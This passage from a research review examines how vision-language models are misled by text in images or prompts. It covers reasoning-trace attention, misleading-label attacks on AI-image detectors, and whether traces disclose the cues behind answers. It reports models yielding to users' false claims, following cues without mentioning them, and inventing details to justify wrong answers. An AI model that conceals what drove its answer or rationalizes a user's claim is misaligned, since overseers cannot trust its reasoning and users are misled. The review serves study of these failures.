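| Classed as fine-tuned on written reasoning (LLaVA-CoT, VLM-R1) | 61.5 | 1.5 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning (four models) | 15.8 | 6.3 |

On the birds, the reasoning-trained group has a large advantage over the small ordinary models but hardly any over the large ones. On hair color it has no advantage. The most closely matched models are two from Alibaba's Qwen team, both with 72 billion parameters. On the birds, the reasoning-trained QVQ had a gap of 34 points and the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL had a gap of 23.

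The classification of VLM-R1 is also doubtful. Its developers call it "R1-style", after DeepSeek-R1, a language model known for learning to reason through reinforcement learning. If VLM-R1 belongs with the reasoning-trained models, that group includes the model with the largest gap of all twelve on the birds, 64 points.

Zhao and colleagues use captions that state something false about the scene, whereas the hint in Balasubramanian and colleagues' prompt is an opinion about the answer ("According to me, the answer is (B)"), which a model can more easily dismiss as a guess. Zhao and colleagues also mainly compare the same model with and without a false caption, which shows how much the caption hurts a reasoning-trained model's performance, while Balasubramanian and colleagues compare different models to show which ones are misled less.

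So the two sets of results are compatible. In both, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are relatively hard to mislead, and Zhao and colleagues found that small open reasoning-trained models are not. Neither result isolates reinforcement learning as the reason. Reinforcement learning showed no benefit in the two comparisons that come closest to isolating it, which are QVQ against Qwen2.5-VL-72B and the four models in the box-drawing test against their starting model.

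### Rewarding the right response to a conflict

Reinforcement learning can also target conflicts directly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, built 20,000 questions with a false premise. One asks "What color is the ball?" about a picture of a dog surfing, and the correct response is to point out that there is no ball. This is again a prompt-text conflict, but here the question implies the false claim, whereas a caption would state it.

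A language model compared each response with a reference answer that rejects the premise, and the reward was:

R(*a*) = +1 if *a* has the same meaning as the reference, and −1 otherwise

Here the model earns the reward only if it handles the conflict correctly. Zhang and colleagues compared this training with supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, and with a prompt that asked the model to check whether the image contains what the question mentions. The table shows the share of responses that accepted something not in the picture, as judged by GPT-4o models. Zhang and colleagues also used a Llama model as a judge, but that model had supplied the training rewards, so the GPT figures are more independent.

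| Model | No change | Prompt to check | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6% | 84.7% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 67.0% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 20.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced the lowest error rate for every model, with 1,000 training questions compared with 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning. Prompting helped LLaVA-1.6 and the larger Qwen model, made no difference for GPT-4o (57.0% with and without it) and made the smaller Qwen model much worse.

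InstructBLIP's improvement isn't real progress, because a model that writes irrelevant text also accepts fewer false premises. During training, its responses became long, repetitive and irrelevant, and their average quality fell from 1.85 to 1.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. The other four models improved in both response quality and resistance to false premises, but their results varied by two to five points from run to run, compared with less than one point under supervised fine-tuning.

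The more serious concern is that every training question had a false premise, so a model could earn the full reward by learning to deny whatever the question assumes. Zhao and colleagues avoided this shortcut by including true captions. Zhang and colleagues did test the trained models on ordinary benchmarks, and Qwen2-VL-7B's scores barely changed on most of them. But several of those benchmarks are multiple-choice, where a model has little opportunity to deny a premise. A better check would be to ask the same open-ended questions about pictures in which the premise is true.

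These models learned to give short answers with no separate reasoning trace, so their gains don't come from longer reasoning. General reasoning training rewards correct answers to questions in which text and picture seldom disagree, so any resistance to misleading text is incidental. Training on conflicts rewards that resistance directly. Waseda and colleagues also targeted conflicts in their fine-tuning, but the conflicts were typographic and they didn't use reinforcement learning.

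## How does a longer reasoning trace change what the model relies on?

As a reasoning trace gets longer, a vision-language model relies less on the picture and more on the words it has already written. This may help explain why reasoning mode usually raised the attack success rate in the tests by Lee and colleagues, but it can't be the whole explanation. A printed label is part of the picture, so if the model only paid less attention to the image, the label would lose influence along with the object. A caption in the prompt is already text, so it wouldn't lose influence in this way.

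The difference could also arise because the model copies the label into its trace, or because the picture is hard to judge and the model relies on the label instead. Almost all the evidence on these two mechanisms comes from images without a misleading label.

### Longer traces and weaker perception

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. On five sets of questions about what a picture shows, all eight hallucinated (gave answers that conflicted with the picture) more often than the original models. The study did not test misleading labels.

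Because training had changed the models' weights, they also varied the length of the trace within a single model, in three ways:

- Token budget: the model may write only a fixed number of tokens.
- Forced continuation: the model stops partway, and the word "Wait" prompts it to go on.
- Steering: Liu and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over its long traces and over its short ones. Adding a small multiple of the difference while the model writes makes the trace longer, and subtracting it makes the trace shorter.

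Accuracy typically rose and then fell as traces got longer. It peaked with shorter traces on perception questions than on reasoning questions such as math problems. An empty trace lowered accuracy on both kinds of question, although Zhao and colleagues had found that suppressing reasoning had little effect on average.

The steering results need some caution because a model probably writes more when a question is hard, so the difference between long and short traces may reflect uncertainty as well as length. A token budget avoids this problem but can cut off the model's reasoning partway.

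Liu and colleagues summarize the trade-off in a score called RH-AUC. At each trace length they measure accuracy on reasoning questions, R, and on perception questions, H, and rescale both to run from 0 to 1. They then sort the results by R and compute the area under the curve:

RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2

Nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.63 on a test with 500 questions of each kind. The table shows four of them.

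| Model | Perception accuracy | Average length, perception questions | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1-7B | 62.3% | 90 tokens | 51.8% | 0.63 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | 62.0% | 140 tokens | 54.0% | 0.55 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 63.3% | 110 tokens | 50.4% | 0.52 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 55.7% | 163 tokens | 44.2% | 0.46 |

The accuracy curves are more informative than the RH-AUC score, which is hard to interpret. ThinkLite had the highest perception accuracy of all nine models but only a middling RH-AUC. If the rescaling is separate for each model, a score of 0.5 can mean either that perception falls steadily as reasoning improves or that the two improve together.

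Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tested this more directly, again without misleading labels, by interrupting traces at commas, periods and line breaks and demanding an answer. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on perception, accuracy at the end of the trace was more than 2% below its peak. Of the wrong answers the model Vision-R1 gave after a full trace, 55.23% came from misreading the picture and 33.05% from faulty logic.

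They estimate that stopping the reasoning earlier could have fixed 32.35% of misreadings. They acknowledge that this is generous, because an error counts as fixable if the model was right at any earlier stop. With five independent stops and a 10% chance of a correct answer at each, 41% of errors would count as fixable by luck alone.

### Attention moves from the picture to the trace

Whenever the language model writes a token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token, and the weights add up to one. The model's attention to the image at that moment is the sum of the weights on the image's tokens. Each new word in the trace receives a share of the same total, so some decline in attention to the image is almost automatic as the trace grows.

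In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tracked these attention shares in eight open models on ordinary visual reasoning questions. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the trace kept rising. Liu and colleagues also saw attention move toward the instructions in the prompt, where a misleading caption would be.

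By the time the model answers, it may be paying little attention to the image. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) studied R1-Onevision-7B, mainly on image descriptions and questions about which objects are present, with no misleading labels. Of the attention that answer tokens split between the image and the trace, less than 4% went to the image. Hallucination rates in the trace and in the answer had a correlation above 0.96, and Ma and colleagues conclude that errors begin in the trace and carry over into the answer.

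The correlation alone can't establish this, since a crowded or blurry picture would cause errors in both places. Zhao and colleagues' false starts are better evidence, because the researchers inserted the error into the trace themselves and accuracy fell.

Ma and colleagues also doubt that fading attention is the main problem, because models that don't write traces have it too. They blame "divergent thinking", in which the model moves by association from what is visible to what it expects. Reasoning steps of this kind contained about five times as many hallucinations as other steps. Making the model less likely to choose words with uncertain support from the image tokens cut one measure of hallucination by 30%.

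That repair might not work against a written label. The image patches containing the word "taxi" may strongly support "taxi", in which case the method would not penalize it.

*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) reports that step-by-step prompts scatter a model's attention over parts of the image that are irrelevant to the question. Its findings don't concern misleading labels, but if the question is about a clock photographed beside a sticky note, the irrelevant part could be the note.

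Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, measured attention to only the image regions needed for the answer, which annotators had boxed for 900 questions. That attention fell by 53.3% to 90.8% between the start of the trace and the end of the answer in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Confident answers with little attention to the image were risky when the question required the model to keep referring to the picture, but harmless in symbolic problems.

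Raghu and Pandev did not test misleading labels, but Lee and colleagues did, and both studies included GLM-4.6V-Flash. In Raghu and Pandev's study, its attention to the evidence fell by 90.8%, the largest fall of any model they tested. Yet in Lee and colleagues' experiment, its reasoning mode followed misleading labels hardly more often than its direct mode. The studies used different images and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a large loss of attention to the evidence doesn't seem to be enough to make a model follow labels.

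### Does the fading cause the errors?

Attention weights alone, like the heat maps for LLaVA, do not show what caused an answer. A weight determines how much of one token's information passes to another, but not whether that information changes the answer. Information also travels indirectly. If the model attended to the clock in the picture while writing "dial", a later token that attends to "dial" is using the picture too, even if it doesn't attend to the picture itself.

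Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, removed the image partway through the model's reasoning to see how much the answer still depended on it. They tested QVQ-72B on math questions with pictures, leaving out the 30.9% it could answer from the text alone. Accuracy was 43.1% with the image available throughout, and 40.9% when they removed it halfway and gave the model only the words of its own trace. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

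Sun and colleagues call a model's declining reliance on an image as its reasoning trace grows "visual forgetting", but the model may rely on the image less because the trace already contains the information it needs. Once a trace lists the angles in a diagram, for example, the diagram adds little. This causes errors only if the trace describes the image wrongly or incompletely.

Sammani and Deligiannis ran a similar test on newer models, deleting the image tokens during generation but keeping the model's internal record of the trace. Deleting up to 59% of the tokens in the full prompt reduced accuracy only very slightly. The model had created the internal record with the picture available, so the record may have contained visual information that the words did not. Both experiments suggest that late in a trace, the answer depends mostly on what the model extracted from the picture earlier,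 but neither included misleading labels.

Lin, Shu and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *DyCo-RL* that low attention to the image causes some errors. They collected 200 wrong answers to math problems with diagrams, and annotators marked where the trace had misread the picture. At those points, the researchers multiplied the attention weights on the image by 1 + λ and rescaled all the weights to add up to one. For example, if the image had 4% of the attention, a λ of 1 would raise its share to about 7.7%.

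Moderately increasing attention to the image corrected some wrong answers, but large increases lowered performance. Increasing attention to the earlier text also helped where the error was in the logic, so the model's mistakes don't always come from neglecting the image. These problems had no misleading labels. In a labeled photograph, increasing attention to the image would strengthen the influence of the label as well as the object.

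### Showing the image again

To keep the model from losing track of the picture, Tian and colleagues inserted the image again at four points in the trace, which raised final accuracy by around 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" also raised attention to the image but improved accuracy less. They conclude that visual forgetting is the fundamental obstacle, but if it were, reinserting the image should have raised accuracy by more than 1.5%.

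Sun and colleagues trained models that receive the image a second time, in compressed form, during reasoning. These models averaged 3.4 points above the previous best across five math benchmarks. They were also trained on a large set of filtered reasoning traces, so the second image input may account for only part of the gain.

Showing the image repeatedly adds computation to each answer. *Remember-R1* (2026) instead proposes training the model to keep using visual evidence throughout an ordinary trace. A model's remarks about checking the picture are not a reliable substitute. In *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), models wrote more of these remarks when the image lacked crucial information, but they had limited ability to decline to answer.

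None of these four studies tested the remedy on misleading labels, where it could easily backfire because showing the clock again also shows the word "taxi" again. An experiment could show the image again in two versions, one with the label visible and one with it covered. If only the covered version helped, the benefit would come from hiding the label rather than from seeing the clock again.

### Copying the label into the trace

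The copying hypothesis explains how a label could gain influence while attention to the image falls. Early in the trace, when attention to the picture is highest, the model reads the note and writes "taxi". The word is then ordinary text in the trace, so the model can use it to generate later tokens without attending to the picture.

Parts of this account have support. Lee and colleagues tested labels in the image, and they give an example in which reasoning mode lists the misleading text among its evidence. The image-removal experiments show that a trace can contain most of the information needed to answer. But no study discussed here tests the whole sequence, so it remains a hypothesis.

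Nor does copying always do harm, since a trace can quote a label as mere writing, as LLaVA-1.5 did with the labeled barn.

A direct test would start with traces that have already quoted the label in an image. Researchers would then change either the trace or the image and let the model continue.

| Change made midway | Prediction if the copied word matters | Prediction if the model keeps using the label in the image |
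|---|---|---|
| Replace the word in the trace, leave the label in the image | Follows the label less often | Little change |
| Leave the word in the trace, cover the label in the image | Little change | Follows the label less often |

The model would have to reprocess the trace after each edit, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, because its stored activations might preserve the old word or the old image. It might also reread the label and write it again, so the first row needs a count of how often that happens. Replacing an unrelated word of similar length would show how much harm editing the trace causes by itself.

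### Relative uncertainty

A label can sway a model without being very persuasive if the picture provides little information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, tested this idea using pictures that conflicted with text in the prompt. (They are not the group that trained models on questions with false premises.) For example, a picture might show a red square while the prompt says that the square has the color of a morpho butterfly's wings, which are blue. They made the picture harder to interpret by shrinking the square, hiding part of it or adding other shapes, and the text harder by requiring more steps of inference.

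They measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answer, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when several are plausible. They showed the model the text alone, giving an entropy Hₜ, and the picture alone, giving Hᵥ. The relative uncertainty is:

ΔH = 2(Hₜ − Hᵥ) / (Hₜ + Hᵥ)

For example, if Hₜ = 0.2 and Hᵥ = 0.6, ΔH is −1, so the model is more certain of the text. Zhang and colleagues then gave the model both sources together. All six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, became steadily less likely to follow the text as ΔH rose.

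Each model has a balance point, the value of ΔH at which it follows the text and the picture equally often. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so they favored the picture unless the text was clearly easier. The LLaVA models were neutral or leaned toward the text. Counting how often a model follows the text can mislead about its preference, because the count also depends on how easy the text and picture are for that model. Qwen2-VL followed the picture more often than Qwen2.5-VL, largely because these pictures were easier for it, but Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger underlying preference for pictures.

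Near the balance point, the favored answer also switched back and forth between the two sources from layer to layer. When one source was much easier, the model settled on it in the early layers.

An invented example shows why the same label can flip one judgment and not another. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an answer is right and the probability that it is wrong, and independent pieces of evidence can be added on this scale. In this example, a false label always subtracts 2 from the log-odds of the correct answer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, with log-odds in brackets.

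| | Easy: clock or taxi? | Hard: real or AI-generated? |
|---|---|---|
| Picture alone | 98% (+3.9) | 60% (+0.4) |
| Picture and label | 87% (+1.9) | 17% (−1.6) |
| Picture and label, with the label counted twice | 47% (−0.1) | 3% (−3.6) |

One label reverses the hard judgment but not the easy one. In the last row, even the easy judgment can fail if the model copies "taxi" from the note into its trace and then treats the copy as new evidence. A trace that described the clock could instead raise the odds of the correct answer.

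Consistent with this account, Lee and colleagues found that compressing or shrinking images that contain labels, which degrades the visual evidence, raised the average attack success rate for two specialized detectors. But the same changes also caused errors on images without labels, so some of the increase is probably ordinary misclassification.

Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty at the answer token and did not study long traces. It is still unknown whether reasoning changes how much the model relies on the text or the picture. One could measure both entropies before and after a trace and check whether the change predicts which source the model follows.

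### Conflict inside long traces

In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected about 7,500 long reasoning traces from three open models. They set up conflicts between two sources at a time, chosen from the picture, the input text and the model's background knowledge. In the picture–text conflicts, the text was in the prompt, not in the image.

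A contradiction in the input doesn't always affect the reasoning, so Tang and colleagues had a language model mark the passages where it did. When the picture and text conflicted, 82% to 90% of traces contained such passages, but these made up only about 2% to 3% of the tokens.

They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to recognize these passages from the model's internal activations. The probe separated them by type of conflict with scores of 93.2% to 98.8%, where 50% is chance. The signal was strongest in the middle-to-late layers. These scores use the highest value within each passage, and the annotation had already marked where the passage began and ended. Detecting conflict token by token was much harder, and in one test the probe missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens. The probe may also be detecting the wording of the marked passages rather than a separate internal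 recognition that the sources disagree.

Next, the researchers tried to push the models toward one source or the other during writing. Pushing toward the source defined as reliable for the test (the picture, in picture–text conflicts) generally helped, while pushing the opposite way often did nothing or made the output worse. One method, which favors words that the probe associates with no conflict, cut obvious errors by about 30% when used to push toward the reliable source.

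Tang and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference that is easier to strengthen than to reverse. But they chose the favorable direction based on which source was correct, without first measuring each model's preference. They also suggest that the preference comes from training that favors context supplied by the user, which should make reliance on the text easier to strengthen than reliance on the picture. A fairer test would be to measure balance points first, as Zhang and colleagues did, and then steer each model in both directions. A LLaVA model that leans toward text might show the opposite asymmetry.

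### When unsupported text helps

False or unsupported statements do not always lead to worse answers. In *HIVE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated captions for each input and used automated detectors to sort them into faithful and hallucinated. They gave models the same task with either a faithful or a hallucinated caption in the prompt. The images had no misleading labels, and the captions were not written to contradict the picture.

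Across four models and four sets of images, the hallucinated caption led to higher accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 77.4% on plant diseases and from 63.9% to 75.6% on skin lesions. In one case, the hallucinated caption described blood vessels that the picture did not support, which suggested a harmless growth. The model correctly called the lesion benign, but called it malignant when given the faithful caption.

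Many of the gains most likely occur because "hallucinated" here includes anything the detectors could not verify. A caption that correctly guesses a plant's disease may count as hallucinated even though it helps the model name the disease. He et al. similarly suggest that speculative captions supply possibilities that cautious descriptions leave out. But accuracy fell again when the captions became too speculative.

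To check whether the unsupported details mattered, they took questions that a model had answered correctly only with the hallucinated caption and masked those details. Accuracy on the three image datasets fell from nearly 100% to between 36% and 70%. Selecting only successes exaggerates the drop, because some of the correct answers were lucky and would not have recurred even without the masking.

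An attacker chooses a false label because it is wrong, so these gains offer no reason to expect "taxi" to help anyone recognize a clock. But they do give some reason to doubt that a model should discard every statement it can't confirm in the picture. A model that writes "this could be a wall clock" in its trace before examining the dial is also going beyond the evidence, and that guess may direct it to the right details.

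## Does the reasoning correct the written label or rationalize it?

Reasoning sometimes corrects misleading text, but when a model follows the text, its trace usually supports the wrong answer too. In one large test, where the misleading text was a user's claim in the prompt, the trace and the answer either both followed the claim or neither did in at least 95% of each model's responses. It is harder to tell whether such a trace is a rationalization, because a made-up justification and a genuine mistake can read the same.

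### Five courses a trace can take

These invented examples all concern the clock beside the "taxi" note.

| What the model does | Example | Rationalization? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the label and rejects it | "The note says taxi, but the object has a dial and two hands. Clock." | No |
| Openly relies on the label | "The note says taxi, so the answer is taxi." | Not by itself |
| Redescribes the picture to fit | "The round part is the headlight of a yellow cab. Taxi." | Yes, if the label led to the description |
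| Reaches the right answer, then reverses | "A dial and two hands, so this is a clock. The answer is taxi." | Only if the model makes up a reason for the change |
| Never mentions the label | "This is most likely a taxi. Taxi." | Only if the model invents other support |

The courses can overlap, since a model can redescribe the picture with or without mentioning the note. Open reliance becomes rationalization if the model doesn't look at the object but gives a reason to trust the note, such as that people usually label things correctly. A trace that never mentions the note can also end in "clock", and the model may then have ignored the note or not noticed it.

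*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) includes cases of redescription in which a model received a target answer as a hint, then invented values that weren't in the picture and did faulty arithmetic to reach that answer.

### Which cues do models disclose?

Balasubramanian and colleagues measured disclosure with 100 pairs of questions about which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. In each pair, the same cue favored the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in the other. They used three cues in the text and three similar ones in the image.

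| | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | A sentence suggesting an answer | A hint printed on the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks around an option | A thicker box around an object |
| Position | Order of the options | Left–right arrangement of the objects |

Only the hint printed on the picture can create a typographic conflict.

They first checked that each cue had a real effect on the model, using McNemar's test. Let *a* be the number of questions the model got right only when the cue favored the right answer, and *b* the number it got right only when the cue favored the wrong one. The test statistic is:

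χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

A χ² value above about 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If *a* is 20 and *b* is 5, the cue gap is 15 points and χ² is 9, so the cue clearly matters. If *a* is 12 and *b* is 8, the gap is 4 points and χ² is 0.8, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

For cues that passed the test, GPT-4.1 sorted the traces into three groups. "Relied" means the model gave its answer at least partly because of the cue, "discarded" means it mentioned the cue but treated it as irrelevant, and "unmentioned" means it didn't mention the cue. The disclosure rates cover only the *a* questions, on which the answer changed with the cue, so Balasubramanian and colleagues count only "relied" as faithful. This is slightly too strict, because some of those answers may have changed by chance. If *b* is 5, perhaps five of the 20 questions in *a* did, and on those a trace can omit the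 cue and still be faithful.

Models trained by reinforcement learning disclosed cues far more often than the others, whose rates were close to zero however much the cues swayed them. But even the reasoning-trained models disclosed image cues less often than text cues. In both images and text, they disclosed hints more often than markings, and almost never admitted relying on the thickness of a box or the left–right arrangement. They therefore disclosed a hint printed on the picture less often than a hint in the prompt, but more often than a thicker box. Balasubramanian and colleagues plot the rates for individual cues but don't list the numbers.

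The rates for the commercial models come from indirect records of their reasoning. OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's trace, and the researchers had to prompt Gemini to write out its reasoning in the answer. These records may therefore omit some disclosures.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models disclose a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Their tests with birds and hair color, which involved no misleading text, fit this idea. All twelve models often cited the background as a reason for classifying a bird, at rates from 41% to 94%, and the ordinary models did so nearly as often as the reasoning-trained ones. No model cited gender as a reason for its hair-color answer in more than 1% of cases, although many mentioned the person's gender. If the idea is right, models that rely on a sticky note should cite it fairly often, since a label is an obvious reason for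 an answer.

**Inconsistent reasoning.** In some traces, the model reasons correctly toward one answer and then gives the other. In one, it describes a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. The model doesn't mention the cue, but the sudden change shows that something is wrong. Balasubramanian and colleagues propose using such reversals as a warning sign when a model doesn't disclose what influenced it. They found more reversals when the cue favored the wrong answer.

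Image cues produced fewer reversals than hints in the prompt, so reversals are a weaker sign of their influence. Models also disclose image cues less often, which makes them harder to detect. One possible reason for the fewer reversals is that a hint in the prompt doesn't change how the model perceives the picture, so the model can work out the right answer before switching to the hinted one. A cue in the image may affect the model's description from the first sentence, in which case the model never reaches the right answer.

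### More disclosure without more resistance

A model can disclose misleading cues more often and still be misled by them more often. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models with misleading wordless marks on the image and misleading hints in the prompt. They counted any mention of a cue, including a rejection, so their measure is broader than disclosure.

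Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked to name the color of a polygon in 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without cues. When marks favored a wrong option, the model chose that option 44 times, and 40 of those answers mentioned no cue. When a misleading hint was added to the marks, it chose the wrong option 49 times, but only six of those answers mentioned neither cue. Counting only the errors that mention no cue would make this look like a large improvement, although the model made five more errors in total.

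Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 had traces that mentioned only the hint, and only eight had traces that mentioned the marks at all. A single score for "mentions a cue" would hide this difference. With a photograph that has both a false caption and a false label, the trace might similarly mention the caption but not the label.

Asking for disclosure didn't reliably help either. On 40 polygon scenes, a prompt asking for visual evidence and a mention of any cues reduced silent errors from six to zero, but the model still chose the wrong option 39 times. On recolored photographs, the same prompt raised the rate of wrong choices from 83.1% to 95.4%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, these errors increased in seven and decreased in three.

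Newer commercial models differ in whether they mention the cues they follow. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, and mentioned them in none of those 19 answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a cue every time. The tasks differ, so these results don't show which model is more likely to disclose the cues it follows.

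### Yielding to a user's claim

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, examined how models reason when a user asserts a wrong answer about a picture. This is a prompt-text conflict in which the pressure comes from the user's stated belief. They counted a trace as yielding if it showed at least one of four signals:

- Visual distortion: the model describes the picture in a way that favors the user's answer, where the picture isn't really ambiguous.
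- Belief-driven reconsideration: the model treats the user's belief as a reason to change its mind, instead of testing it against the picture.
- Reversal without evidence: the model reaches the right answer, then switches to the user's without citing anything new in the picture.
- Post-hoc rationalization: the model acknowledges the right answer, then constructs another interpretation of the picture to accommodate the user.

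The first and last signals are closest to rationalization as defined here. Islam and colleagues don't report a separate rate for each signal, so their overall rates measure how often models yielded, not how often they rationalized.

The questions involved analog clocks, pathology images, math figures and photographs that test for racial stereotypes. For each model, the test included only questions the model had answered correctly without pressure. The user's claim came either with the question or in a second message, after the model had answered. The table gives the share of responses in which the model yielded, averaged over five forms of pressure.

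| Model | With the question: trace / answer | In a second message: trace / answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 17.9% / 17.0% | 23.5% / 23.6% |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 37.1% / 36.9% | 10.9% / 10.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 43.5% / 40.1% | 52.1% / 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 44.1% / 43.4% | 44.5% / 44.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 61.4% / 59.6% | 56.7% / 54.5% |

Models rarely gave the right answer after accepting the false claim in their reasoning. Claude did so most often, in 3.3% of responses when the claim came with the question and 0.8% when it came later.

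How models yield seems to depend on the task. On the clocks, 86% to 100% of yielding traces first went wrong when the model read the picture, depending on the model. On the stereotype questions, 64% to 100% first went wrong when the model took up the user's belief. These figures are rough, because the automated judges agreed with individual human annotators about where the yielding began on only 47% to 65% of the traces.

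The judges were much more reliable on whether a trace yielded at all. Two models judged each response, and a third broke ties. On 200 responses that three of the researchers also labeled, the judges' verdict matched the human majority 97% of the time. Islam and colleagues found no consistent sign that judges favored models from their own company. They also tried three other wordings of each form of pressure and found that the form mattered about twice as much as the wording.

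Models yielded most often on the pathology questions, in 62.7% of traces when the claim came with the question. These results need more caution because every pathology question was yes-or-no, so any wrong answer matches the user's. Asking the same questions again without pressure would show how many answers change anyway. However, Islam and colleagues required signs of yielding in the trace, so pure guessing is unlikely to explain most of that rate.

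### The same kind of label, accepted and dismissed

Lee and colleagues print two example responses to file paths that appear as text in images. The model accepts a path implying AI generation but dismisses one claiming authenticity, which shows that a model can read a label without accepting it. Both responses mention the path, so a test that only checked for mentions would treat them alike.

The attack success rates suggest that these examples are typical, even for commercial models. On Ivy-Fake, a misleading path overturned 97.39% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct verdicts on real photographs but only 13.79% on generated images. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 79.51% and 17.41%.

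The first response looks like rationalization and the second like correction, but both could have the same cause. The models may have a sensible rule that a claim of authenticity deserves more suspicion. Or they may already lean toward "fake" and then accept text that agrees with that verdict and dismiss text that doesn't, in which case neither response would result from checking.

The two examples use different pictures, so they can't show whether the model follows a rule about the text or defends its first impression. A better test would put each path on the same pictures, including some that the model judges "real" and some that it judges "fake" when there is no text. If the model follows a rule, it should treat a given path the same way on both groups, but if it defends its first impression, it should accept whichever path agrees with that impression.

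### Why reading the trace is not enough

Suppose a photograph shows an object beside a note reading "taxi", and the model's reasoning trace mentions a headlight that the object doesn't have. The model may have settled on "taxi" because of the note and then made up the headlight to match. The note may instead have distorted the model's perception, so that it detected a headlight. Or the photograph may be so blurry that the model would have made the same mistake without the note. The trace could be identical in all three cases, but only the first is clearly rationalization.

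Calling a reasoning trace a rationalization is a claim about what caused it, and therefore about what the model would have written if the label had been different. Testing that claim requires changing something, such as the label, and running the model again.

The simplest change is to replace "taxi" with another wrong word, such as "lamp", and leave the rest of the photograph alone. The label shaped the description if the model now reports a lampshade instead of a headlight, but not if it describes a dial each time. Each version needs several runs, because a model's wording varies even when the input is the same. A swap can't show whether the model invented a detail to fit the label or misperceived the object because of it, since both depend on the label. To test that, one could ask about details, such as whether the object has hands, in a separate conversation where the model doesn't have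 to name the object.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to objects in ordinary photographs with no misleading text. An editing program removed one object, such as a backpack, and eight open models answered the same question about both versions. The size of the effect is half the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the answers:

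Shift = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ(original) − *p*ₖ(edited)|

If adding the "taxi" note lowered the probability of "clock" from 95% to 35% and raised "taxi" from 5% to 65%, the shift would be 0.6. A model with faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift. The traces didn't do this reliably. They sometimes left out objects that caused large shifts and mentioned objects that caused very small ones.

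Explanations that the models wrote after answering matched the shifts better than reasoning they wrote beforehand, so making a model reason first doesn't guarantee a more accurate account of its decision. The automated check for mentions was right in 92.2% of 141 sampled cases, so some of the mismatch comes from measurement error.

Researchers can interrupt the reasoning trace and make the model answer immediately, as Tian and colleagues did. If the model answers "taxi" before writing anything and at every later point, the reasoning probably came after the decision. If it starts with "clock" and switches once it discusses the note, the discussion probably influenced the answer. An early answer isn't necessarily final, though, because later reasoning might still have changed it.

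Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied language models on text-only problems and found that the traces of ordinary chat models and reasoning models often justified answers the models had already reached. Models trained to imitate another model's traces depended heavily on their own. The study also found that a trace can influence the answer without faithfully reflecting the reasoning, so evidence of that influence doesn't rule out rationalization. For example, a written label can lead a model to describe a headlight that isn't in the picture, and that false detail can then lead it to answer "taxi".

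Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had accepted the user's wrong answer under all five forms of pressure. They replaced the model's reasoning trace with the correct one it had written without pressure, kept the picture and the user's claim, and let the model write only the answer. This corrected 79.2% of the 144 answers on math figures and 31.4% of the 102 on pathology images. They conclude that wrong reasoning causes the wrong answers when a problem requires a long derivation.

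Another experiment by Rahimiakbar and colleagues weakens that conclusion. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a set of 50 recolored photographs with misleading marks and hints, varied the text before its answer, and checked which option it favored.

| Text placed before the answer | Correct, of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The trace it wrote with the misleading cues | 3 |
| The trace it wrote without them | 30 |
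| Only the answer it gave without them | 38 |
| The trace it wrote without them, with the answer removed | 1 |

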